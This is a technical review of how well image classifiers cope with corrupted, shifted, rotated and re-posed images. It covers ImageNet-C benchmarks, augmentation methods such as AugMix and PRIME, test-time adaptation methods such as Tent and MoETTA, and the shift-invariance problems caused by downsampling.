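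*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduces ImageNet-ES Diverse, a newer version that replaces the glowing screen with printed pictures and uses six lighting conditions instead of two. Its test set has 192,000 images, compared with 64,000 in the original, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025). Printed pictures reflect the lamps as ordinary objects do, so changes in the room's light affect them more naturally. They are still flat, though, and the studio has no rain, snow or fog. Testing those conditions requires waiting for bad weather and taking pictures outdoors, as Sakaridis and colleagues did.

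## Training and adaptation methods judged on ImageNet-C

Training on altered images lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 53.6 without any change to the network's design. The network may now tolerate damaged images better in general, or the new training images may have happened to resemble those in ImageNet-C. Both explanations fit the score, but we would expect improvement on camera damage that the test leaves out, such as glare, only if the first is true.

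### Training on one kind of damage

Training a network on noisy images works very well for the same kind of noise. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained versions of ResNet-50, each on images with a different distortion, to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. Each network beat human observers, who saw every picture for a fifth of a second, on the distortion it was trained on. On other distortions, it did slightly better than an ordinary network in a few cases and worse in others.

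Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other. Training on eight distortions, with one of the two noises left out, hardly helped. These networks labelled only 11% to 14% of images correctly under the missing noise, compared with about 6% for guessing and more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

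Geirhos and colleagues used about a fifth of ImageNet and applied only one distortion to each training picture, although a few of the distortions were themselves combinations. Their result therefore left open whether training on a richer mixture of alterations would generalize better.

### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried such a mixture. For every training photograph, their program works as follows:

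1. It makes three altered copies. For each copy it picks one to three operations at random, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels, and applies them one after another at random strengths.
2. It blends the three copies, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. It blends the result with the original photograph in a random proportion.
4. It repeats the whole procedure to get a second altered version.

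If the original makes up 40% of the final blend and the three copies have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the copies make up 30%, 18% and 12% of it. Blending keeps the picture recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations can ruin it.

The network also has to give similar answers for all three versions. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\text{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\,p_1;\,p_2),$$

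where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary penalty for mislabelling the original photograph, $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities the network assigns to the classes for the three versions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. That term, the consistency loss, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With $M$ as the average of the three predictions,

$$\text{JS}=\tfrac13\big(\text{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M]+\text{KL}[p_1\|M]+\text{KL}[p_2\|M]\big),$$

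where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Take two classes, and let the network give "bus" a probability of 0.9 for the original and for one altered version but 0.3 for the other. The average is 0.7 and the loss is about 0.19. If all three predictions agree, the loss is zero.

To follow ImageNet-C's training rule, Hendrycks and colleagues left contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which covers part of the picture) out of AugMix, and they used no noise or blur. They kept some other operations that alter colours, such as reducing the number of colour levels. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Hendrycks and Dietterich had published a lower mCE of 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50, so the 68.4 is comparable only with the 80.6. Later papers that start from 76.7 report 65.3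 for AugMix, a similar improvement.

Experiments on CIFAR-10-C, the version with tiny images, separate the contributions of the parts:

| Training of a Wide ResNet | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% |
| Random chains of operations | 17.0% |
| Random chains and consistency loss | 14.7% |
| Random chains and blending | 13.1% |
| All three (AugMix) | 11.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the variety of the operations, though the proportions may differ on full-size images.

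AugMix also brought the networks' confidence closer to their accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, the typical gap between the two fell from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points, averaged over four networks. This improvement may matter as much as accuracy for a system that must hand over control when its confidence is low.

Suspiciously, though, the two largest improvements in the ImageNet results were on contrast (a corruption error of 58 instead of 79) and motion blur (66 instead of 84), two corruptions whose operations Hendrycks and colleagues had deliberately kept out of training.

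### PRIME

*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) kept AugMix's blending but replaced its list of familiar operations with three families of random transformations. One family applies a small random filter to the image, another smoothly warps it, and the third remaps its colours. Within each family, the transformations are as random as possible for a given strength and smoothness. The researchers chose the maximum strengths by eye so that objects stayed recognisable.

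In one comparison, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 with ordinary training, 65.3 with AugMix and 57.5 with PRIME. Its clean accuracy was 77.0% with PRIME, slightly above the 76.1% with ordinary training. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, however, PRIME lowered clean accuracy from 88.0% to 85.9%.

PRIME's lead over AugMix is larger on heavily corrupted images. At severity 5, PRIME labelled 37.6% of images correctly and AugMix 26.5%. At severity 1, the difference was only 2.2 points (68.9% against 66.7%). Even the mildest noise in ImageNet-C is heavier than most cameras produce, so the severity 1 difference is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

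Each family helped against particular corruptions. On the 100-category subset, random colour changes alone raised accuracy under noise from 27.3% to 67.4% but left accuracy under weather corruptions almost unchanged (54.8% before, 54.4% after). Random filters raised weather accuracy to 66.6%. Modas and colleagues explain the effect on noise by noting that a photograph blended with a randomly recoloured copy of itself looks grainy, even though the program never adds noise.

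Modas and colleagues also measured how closely images altered by PRIME and AugMix resemble those in ImageNet-C. They used each method to make 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 photographs. For each of the 75 ImageNet-C versions of the same photograph, they then found the closest match, using a separate network to measure distance. On average, PRIME's closest match was less than half as far away as AugMix's. They offer this as a likely reason for PRIME's better score, but the same result would be expected if much of the score came from preparation for this particular test.

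### How much of the gain survives on unfamiliar corruptions

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tried to distinguish general tolerance of corruption from preparation for particular corruptions. They first found that training on overlaid, shifted copies of pictures improved accuracy under motion blur, even though the training used no blur operation, because the overlaid copies look blurred. AugMix also overlays shifted copies, which probably accounts for much of its improvement on motion blur.

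To measure resemblance in general, they used the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, which turns each image into a list of numbers. They ran 100 images through the network before and after a transformation $t$ and averaged the change. The result, $f(t)$, describes what the transformation does to images. The distance between a training method and a corruption is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|,$$

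where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 alterations that the method can produce, and $\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]$ is the average over 100 random draws of the corruption.

They used the minimum distance because a few training images similar to a corruption are enough to keep error on it low, which an average distance would not reflect. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error under impulse noise stayed low until the share of images with impulse noise was almost zero.

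They then trained a network for each of the 512 possible subsets of nine common operations and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a smaller distance correlated with a lower error (rank correlation above 0.6), but brightness was a clear exception.

To find out what happens without the resemblance, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions from filters and noise patterns available online, and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C. These include sparkles, checkerboards, wave patterns and refraction. They adjusted the severities so that an ordinarily trained network found the new set about as hard as ImageNet-C, and they fixed the selection procedure before looking at how any training method performed. The table gives the reduction in ResNet-50's error on each set, in percentage points, calculated from their results.

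| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar set | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (operations tuned for clean accuracy) | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| AugMix with DeepAugment (images passed through a distorted network) | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| Adversarial noise training | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise added to square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |

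AugMix and Patch Gaussian score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar set Patch Gaussian is hardly better than ordinary training. Modas and colleagues later tested PRIME on the same set. It kept about 61% of its ImageNet-C gain, and its lead over AugMix shrank from 6.7 points to 3.1.

Models whose robustness comes mainly from something other than augmentation did about as well on the dissimilar set as on ImageNet-C, and some did better, so the dissimilar set is not simply harder. A vision transformer, for example, had an error of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on the dissimilar set.

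The exact shares depend heavily on two of the ten new corruptions, though. One, a pattern of dark specks, looks so much like impulse noise that Mintun and colleagues suspect their distance measure failed on it. The other is a checkerboard. Without these two, AugMix's gain on the new set falls to 3.1 points, and AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian gain almost nothing. The set is also artificial. No camera produces a checkerboard, so a poor score on one is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a factory or a car.

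A better ImageNet-C score therefore reflects both general tolerance of corruption and training on alterations similar to those in the test. Roughly a third to two thirds of the gain seems to be general for methods that use varied alterations, but most of it is not for methods built around noise. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich provide for tuning don't help separate the two effects, because they resemble the fifteen test corruptions.

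It still makes sense to train on the corruptions expected in deployment, such as dusty-looking images for a camera whose lens will collect dust. But if a model scores well on ImageNet-C because its training images resembled the benchmark's corruptions, that score is not evidence that the model will handle dust.

### Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics

All these methods require guessing in advance how the camera will corrupt images. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts the model using the unlabeled, corrupted images it receives in use.

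The simplest version changes only the means and standard deviations stored in batch-normalisation layers, which ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks contain. These layers subtract the mean from each filter's output and divide by the standard deviation, so that later layers receive numbers on the same scale. The stored values normally come from the training images, so they no longer fit when fog or noise changes the filters' outputs.

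Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the stored values with a weighted average of old and new:

$$\mu_{\text{new}}=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{new}}=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2,\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+N}.$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the mean and variance from training, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are those of the $n$ incoming images, and $w$ is the weight of the incoming values. A larger $N$ gives the training values more weight.

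Suppose a filter's output had a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 1.0 in training, and in fog its mean falls to 0.8 and its variance to 0.16 (a standard deviation of 0.4). An output of 1.2 is above average in fog, but normalizing with the training values gives $(1.2-2.0)/1.0=-0.8$, which later layers treat as weak. Normalizing with the fog values gives $(1.2-0.8)/0.4=+1.0$. With $N=16$ and eight foggy images, $w$ is one third, the mean is 1.6, the variance is 0.72 and the result is about $-0.5$, so eight images correct only part of the error.

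The method needs no labels and no further training, and it lowered the mCE of every network in the table:

| Network (mCE) | Not adapted | Groups of 8 images | Groups of thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

Adapting to even one image lowered the ordinary network's mean corruption error to 71.4 when the normalization statistics from training kept most of the weight. When those statistics were given no weight, adaptation needed about eight images to match the unadapted network, and 16 to 32 images gave most of the gain. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reports the same kind of improvement.

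ImageNet-C scores with and without adaptation measure different things. The benchmark normally treats each image separately, but Schneider and colleagues gave the network groups of images that all had the same corruption at the same severity, which provided a good deal of information about what to correct. When they mixed the corruptions together, the benefit nearly vanished, with adaptation reducing ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

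They argue that many cameras face one condition for a long time, such as a medical scanner or an inspection camera with dirt on the lens. That seems right, and the adapted score is the fairer measure for such cameras, but it is the wrong one for an online service that receives photographs from thousands of different phones.

The formula also implies that the classes need to be balanced, because the incoming averages depend on what is in the pictures as well as on the damage. If a car is stuck in traffic, most of the pictures show vehicles, so a strong response to vehicles becomes part of the average and the layer subtracts it. ImageNet-C doesn't reveal this weakness because its test images are spread evenly over 1,000 categories.

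Newer models gain less from adaptation. Schneider and colleagues tested ResNeXt-101 networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Adaptation left one network's mCE almost unchanged (51.7 before, 51.6 after) and worsened a larger network's mCE from 45.7 to 47.3. Vision transformers usually have no stored averages to replace, since their normalisation layers work on each image separately.

The averages may still be useful for warning an operator that conditions have changed. ResNet-50 made more mistakes the further the incoming values were from the stored ones. A straight line fitted to a single corruption predicted accuracy on that corruption to within one or two points. Estimates fitted on a different corruption from the same group were off by 5 to 15 points, which is too rough to certify a model but probably good enough for a warning.

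### Entropy minimisation

*Tent* (2020) introduced a method that goes further and trains the model during use. Without labels it cannot minimise mistakes, so it minimises uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the prediction:

$$H(\hat y)=-\sum_c p(\hat y_c)\log p(\hat y_c),$$

where $p(\hat y_c)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is zero when the model puts everything on one class and highest when it spreads its probability evenly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes what changes: for each batch of images, Tent adjusts the two numbers with which a batch-normalisation layer rescales and shifts each filter's output, so as to lower the average entropy.

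Tent's entropy minimization relies on confident predictions being right more often than hesitant ones. This is usually true, but the method doesn't check it. If a foggy picture shows a bus and the model gives "truck" 0.6 and "bus" 0.4, raising "truck" to 0.9 cuts the entropy from 0.67 to 0.33 but makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. A model can even reach zero entropy by giving the same confident answer to every picture. A long run of pictures from one class pushes it in that direction, so Tent, too, is safest with varied batches.

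Two later methods add safeguards. EATA skips images whose prediction entropy is above a threshold, because learning from very uncertain images can lower accuracy (*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, 2024). SAR looks for parameter values where small changes hardly affect the entropy, so that one bad update does less damage.

### Conditions that change or mix

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for adapting a deployed model to changing conditions when it isn't told that they have changed, such as when a car drives from snow into rain and then into the night. The two main dangers are error accumulation, in which early mistakes become the basis for later updates and grow, and catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses abilities it had before deployment. Some methods counter these by restoring part of the model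 to its original settings from time to time.

Maharana and colleagues point out that a model that forgets loses the performance its developers validated before release. This matters to anyone who must approve a system, because after a week of updates the model on the road differs from the one that was tested.

Different conditions can also arrive mixed together, as when a server handles pictures from many cameras. In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this by shuffling all fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5 into one stream, in batches of 64. They also built a harder stream, "potpourri", which adds drawings, artworks and unusually difficult photographs. Another, "potpourri+", also includes undamaged ImageNet pictures to check for forgetting.

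MoETTA is designed around the finding that different corruptions call for different updates. In the MoETTA experiments, running Tent on each corruption separately produced changes in noticeably different directions, and the changes for one corruption were almost unrelated to those for the others. MoETTA therefore gives each normalisation layer several sets of adjustments. A small router picks one set for each image and adds it to the original settings, which stay fixed. The method also skips uncertain images, as EATA does, and includes a penalty that keeps the router from sending every image to the same set.

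| Accuracy | Vision transformer, mixed corruptions | ConvNeXt, mixed corruptions | ConvNeXt, potpourri |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5% | 54.8% | 53.9% |
| Tent | 63.2% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| SAR | 60.8% | 61.7% | 61.2% |
| EATA | 64.3% | 64.5% | 62.7% |
| BECoTTA | 61.6% | 50.2% | 28.3% |
| MoETTA | 67.2% | 67.4% | 65.7% |

Adaptation can thus work on mixed streams. Tent improved the vision transformer by almost eight points, whereas recomputing averages had not improved ResNet-50 on shuffled corruptions. This is probably because Tent learns one compromise setting over many batches, while recomputed averages are taken over a mixture of corruptions and don't match any single image.

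Whether a safeguard helps, and by how much, depends on the network. EATA's filter and other refinements added about one point to Tent's result on the vision transformer but nearly six on ConvNeXt. SAR's precautions improved accuracy on ConvNeXt but lowered it on the transformer.

Adaptation can also make a model much less accurate. BECoTTA, an earlier method that also chooses among several sets of adjustments, lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy on potpourri from 53.9% to 28.3%, and its results varied by about 20 points between repeated runs. Without the penalty on its router, MoETTA was 26.3% accurate on the stream of mixed corruptions, less than half the transformer's accuracy with no adaptation. Skipping uncertain pictures made almost no difference on that stream, but it raised MoETTA's accuracy from 57.6% to 66.2% when the stream also contained artworks and undamaged pictures.

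Fan and colleagues tuned some of their settings, and their published search over the number of alternatives used the same kind of stream as the test. An engineer in the field has no labels for such tuning, so the gains in use may be smaller. Adaptation also makes the model slower. Tent took 2.3 times as long as the unadapted model, MoETTA 2.5 times and SAR 4.4 times, which may be too slow for a car.

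### Adapting CLIP

Methods for CLIP can avoid the need for batches. Test-time prompt tuning makes many altered views of a single picture, discards the views on which CLIP is least confident, and adjusts the numbers that represent the wording of the label phrases until the remaining predictions agree more strongly. It does not require image conditions to stay the same or classes to be balanced.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* compares 23 methods on the same CLIP model, which labels 25.5% of severity 5 corrupted images correctly without adaptation. Prompt tuning left that figure almost unchanged, although it raised average accuracy on four sets of natural shifts from 57.2% to 59.9%. The best method on corruptions, BATCLIP, reached 30.9%. Seven of the 23 did worse than no adaptation.

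In one experiment, raising the number of prompt-tuning steps from 1 to 20 improved accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took about 15 times as long. Adding more altered views of each image gave a similar gain with a single step. When updates carried over from one image to the next, accuracy collapsed unless the researchers reset the model periodically.

Two methods failed almost completely on corruptions. R-TPT, a form of prompt tuning designed to resist deliberate attacks, scored 4.5%, and BCA, which keeps running estimates of each class and its frequency, scored 3.9%. Both had beaten unadapted CLIP on the natural shifts, so testing only on those would not have revealed the problem.

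## Tests of rotation, translation and change of viewpoint

Most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, apart from elastic stretching, leave a picture's contents in place, so the test measures little about spatial distortions such as a tilted camera. People hardly notice a tilt of ten degrees. Researchers long expected convolutional networks to cope with small movements too, because these networks apply the same filters across the whole image and are normally trained with random crops.

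In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested how rotations and shifts alone affect image classifiers. A standard ResNet-50 correctly labelled 76% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, 63% after a random rotation and shift, and 31% when they chose the most harmful combination for each picture.

### A grid of 775 variants

The test turns a picture by an angle $\theta$ around its centre, then shifts it by $\delta u$ pixels horizontally and $\delta v$ vertically. A pixel at position $(u,v)$, measured from the centre, moves to $(u',v')$, where

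$$u'=u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+\delta u,\qquad v'=u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta+\delta v.$$

For example, a 30° rotation moves the point (100, 0) to about (87, 50), and a horizontal shift of 24 pixels then moves it to (111, 50). The program interpolates between pixels where necessary and fills the empty corners with black.

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to 24 pixels, roughly 10% of the image size, in each direction. They tried every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles two degrees apart, which makes 775 variants of each picture. The worst-case score counts a picture as correct only if the network labels every variant correctly.

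| Allowed changes | Accuracy on a random variant | Accuracy on the worst variant |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| Rotations only | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| Both | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Few people accidentally tilt a phone by as much as 30°, so even the random test is probably harsher than ordinary use. Still, ten random variants of a picture were often enough to cause an error. The network got all ten right for only 47.8% of pictures.

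Turning or shifting a picture also pushes part of it out of the frame, so the network might fail because part of the object is missing. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas, so nothing was lost, and trained new networks on pictures prepared the same way. Accuracy fell even further, from 73.6% on unaltered pictures to 46.6% on random variants and 15.4% on the worst, so lost borders can't explain the failures.

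The black corners don't explain the errors either. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, an ordinary network had a worst-case accuracy of only 5.4% when mirrored parts of the picture filled the gaps. The filling does affect a network trained on rotated pictures. One trained with black gaps had a worst-case accuracy of 59.9% when tested with black gaps and 40.6% when tested with mirrored filling.

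### Why gradient search misses the worst variants

Attackers who alter individual pixels usually follow the gradient. They calculate which small change would increase the network's error most, make that change, and repeat. This method hardly works with rotations and shifts. After 200 such steps, ResNet-50's accuracy was still 63.1%, about the same as when each image was rotated and shifted once at random.

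Engstrom and colleagues plotted the network's error against the rotation angle and the shift, and found many separate peaks, most of them low. Gradient search climbs to the nearest peak and stops, even if the error there is too small to change the label. A network can also fail at one angle, classify the image correctly a few degrees later, and then fail again.

A pixel attack on a picture 224 pixels wide and high can adjust about 150,000 numbers, which gives a gradient search many ways to keep increasing the error. A rotation combined with a shift has only three numbers to adjust. With so few, a gradient search gets stuck more easily, but it becomes practical to test every point on a grid. A tester who reports good robustness to rotation after a gradient search alone has probably missed most of the failures. Even the grid gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since a harmful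 angle may lie between two grid points.

### Training for the worst case

Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised ImageNet accuracy on random variants from 63.4% to 68.6%, but worst-case accuracy only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Training on a wider range of rotations and shifts raised worst-case accuracy to 33.9%.

Random augmentation lowers the average error, but a network with a low average error can still fail on at least one of a picture's 775 variants. If errors were independent, a network would need to be right on about 99.86% of variants to get all 775 right for a third of the pictures. Real errors cluster on difficult pictures, so the required accuracy is lower, but occasional failures still greatly reduce the share of pictures with every variant right.

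The ImageNet result may understate what augmentation can do. On CIFAR-10, the same method raised worst-case accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9%. On ImageNet, the augmented network also lost ten points of clean accuracy, falling to 66.0%. Another method that trained on rotated and shifted pictures lost none, so something else about the augmented run, perhaps its training settings, may have hurt its performance.

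That other method is worst-of-10 training. For each training picture, the program draws ten random variants, runs the network on all of them, and trains on the one with the highest error. In symbols, it looks for network weights $w$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le 10}\mathcal{L}\big(f_w(T_i(x)),y\big)\Big],$$

where $T_1,\dots,T_{10}$ are the random rotations and shifts and $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty for a wrong label. Training therefore concentrates on the variants that the network still gets wrong. Worst-case accuracy rose to 52.8%, and clean accuracy stayed at 76.1%. Training took roughly six times as long.

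Engstrom and colleagues also tested voting. Their program makes several copies of a picture, turns each by up to 15° and shifts it by up to 5%, and returns the most common label. This can correct errors that occur only at isolated angles, because most of the copies are turned away from those angles. Voting raised the worst-of-10 network's worst-case accuracy from 52.8% to 56.5%, but lowered its clean accuracy by about one point. It also raised the ordinary network's worst-case accuracy from 31.4% to 40.2%. Voting requires no retraining, which makes it attractive to a company that has bought a model it can't change, but each extra copy adds computing time.

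Training a network against pixel attacks does not make it robust to rotation and shift. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained this way had a worst-case accuracy of 1.2% under these changes, compared with 26.0% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way did slightly better than an ordinary one, with 6.0% against 2.8%.

### How downsampling breaks tolerance to shifts

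When a picture moves one pixel to the right, the output of a sliding filter does too, which is called shift equivariance. If the network then adds up each filter's output over the whole picture, the total stays the same, which is called shift invariance.

Both properties depend on keeping the filter's output at every position. But real networks save computation by downsampling (keeping only every second value), usually at several layers. Max-pooling, a common form, takes the largest value in each small group.

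*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example. Max-pooling in pairs turns the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the signal by one pixel, to 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, changes the output to 1, 1, 1, 1. The alternating pattern disappears, although the input contains the same shapes.

Downsampling can cause aliasing, in which a pattern that changes too quickly for the sampling looks like a different pattern. The same effect makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards. With five rounds of downsampling by two, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in both directions, or one in 1,024 whole-pixel shifts, are sure to leave the network's internal pattern intact.

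Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often moving a picture by one pixel changes a network's answer. When they shrank pictures, placed them on a black background and moved them by one pixel, the answer changed up to 30% of the time. When they cropped pictures as in normal training and moved the crop by one pixel, ResNet-50's answer changed for 6% of pictures in one software package's version and 14% in another's. These lower figures are the better guide to ordinary photographs, which are not usually shrunk and placed on a black background, but they are still high for a difference that nobody can see.

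Azulay and Weiss found that random cropping teaches a network to ignore small shifts mainly in pictures that resemble the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. Nearly all of ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer for pictures very similar to the training images, but did so almost 30% of the time for the least similar ones. A security camera that films small figures near the edge of the frame produces mostly pictures unlike the training images.

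### Blurring before downsampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before sampling it. Zhang splits max-pooling into two steps and blurs between them. The network first takes the maximum of each neighbouring pair at every position, which turns the example signal into 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. It then replaces each value with a weighted average of itself (½) and its two neighbours (¼ each). Finally, it keeps every second value.

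| | Original | Shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Ordinary max-pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Max-pooling with blur | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

The two results still differ, but by 0.25 at each position instead of by a full 1 at half of them.

On ImageNet, Zhang measured how often ResNet-50 gave the same label to two randomly shifted copies of a picture. A somewhat stronger blur raised agreement from 89.2% to 91.3%, so disagreements fell by about a fifth. Doubling the number of layers raised agreement by only 0.6 points. The blur also raised clean accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, which is surprising because blurring discards information, and improved the network's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.4 to 73.4.

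Blurring takes little computation and seems worth including, but it only partly solves the problem. Azulay and Weiss tested the blurred networks on shrunken pictures and found that a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time. This happens because networks apply thresholds after the blur, at nearly every layer. Suppose a single bright point, once blurred and downsampled, gives 0, 4, 4, 0 in one position and 1, 6, 1, 0 in the next. Both add up to 8, so the shift has not changed the total. But if the next layer passes on only values above 5, the first signal becomes all zeros and the second keeps its 6.

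Networks without downsampling avoid the problem completely. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10 that was perfectly invariant to shifts, but this approach would require too much computation for large pictures. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes adaptive sampling, which selects the set of values to keep based on the picture's content. In the example above, the network could always keep the set with the larger total, which is 1, 1, 1, 1 before and after the shift.

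Vision transformers have the same weakness, since cutting a picture into patches is also a form of downsampling. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) modified XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers, by filtering out at every stage of the network the fine detail that causes aliasing. They compared the result with the ordinary version and with adaptive sampling. To get worst-case scores, they tried 169 shifts of each picture, either up to six pixels in each direction in whole-pixel steps or up to three in half-pixel steps.

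| XCiT-Small | Clean accuracy | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel-step shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

The alias-free network removes nearly all of the loss, but training takes seven times as long. The shifts in the table wrap around, so anything that leaves one side of the picture reappears on the other, which doesn't happen with a real camera. In a more realistic test that moved the crop instead, the alias-free network was again the most robust, and a plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy.

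### ImageNet-P and stability between frames

Alongside ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second test, ImageNet-P, for small changes. It turns each ImageNet test picture into short sequences of more than 30 frames. In one sequence, the picture slides sideways one pixel per frame. In others, it rotates, changes size or tilts slightly, as if the camera had moved around it. Six more sequences add noise, blur, snow or brightness.

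The score is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the model changes its answer. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each,

$$\text{FP}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big\{f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big\},$$

where $x^{(i)}_j$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$. The noise sequences are an exception: their frames don't follow from one another, so the formula compares each with the clean first frame. As with mCE, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's result, which gives the flip rate, and average over the ten kinds of change. ResNet-50 scores 58.0, and lower is better.

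The table shows flip probabilities for the four spatial changes, with Zhang's results for ResNet-50 with and without blurring.

| Change between frames | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 11.01% | 4.86% | 3.78% |
| Rotation | 13.10% | 6.79% | 5.67% |
| Tilt | 7.05% | 4.01% | 3.44% |
| Size | 23.53% | 11.32% | 9.45% |

At 30 frames a second, a flip probability of 4.86% means the label changes about one and a half times per second while an object drifts slowly across the view. Blurring reduces these flips by 22%. A system could smooth out many of the remaining flips by tracking the object over several frames, but not if it acts on single frames.

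The flip probability does not measure whether an answer is right. A model that labels every picture a bus would score zero, the best possible result, while a change from a wrong label to the right one counts against a model. The test is therefore useful only alongside accuracy, but the two measures can rank models differently. VGG-19, an older network, is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean pictures, yet its answers flip slightly less often when the picture shifts.

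### Viewpoint and pose

Testing robustness to changes of viewpoint requires new photographs or a 3D model, because some surfaces go out of view and others come into view as a camera moves around an object. Rotating a photograph of a bus, for example, can't show the bus from behind or above.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain background. Inception v3 labelled 83% of ordinary views correctly, so the artificial look of the images did little harm. The researchers then placed each object at random positions, distances and orientations. For the median object, the network labelled only 3.09% of these poses correctly. In some cases, turning an object by 8 to 10 degrees made a correct answer wrong.

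The 3% figure comes from random poses, which include upside-down buses and objects so far away that they look tiny, so it doesn't predict how often the network would fail on the road. The network's correct answers were mostly for objects close to the camera. But unusual poses do occur, especially in accidents, and Alcorn and colleagues found real photographs of vehicles in such poses that the network also misclassified.

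Running a second network as a check might not catch these errors. ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs as Inception v3, also failed on 99.4% of the poses that Inception v3 misclassified. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection, failed on 75.5%. Extra training on harmful poses of the 30 objects also generalised poorly to other objects of the same classes.

Web-scale training has reduced the problem without removing it. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, studied nine pretrained networks using pictures taken all the way around household objects. They called a view unstable if a small movement of the camera greatly changed the network's internal description of the picture. For a view $v$ with neighbouring views $N(v)$, the instability score is

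$$\text{ins}(v)=\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)}d\big(f(I_v),f(I_u)\big),$$

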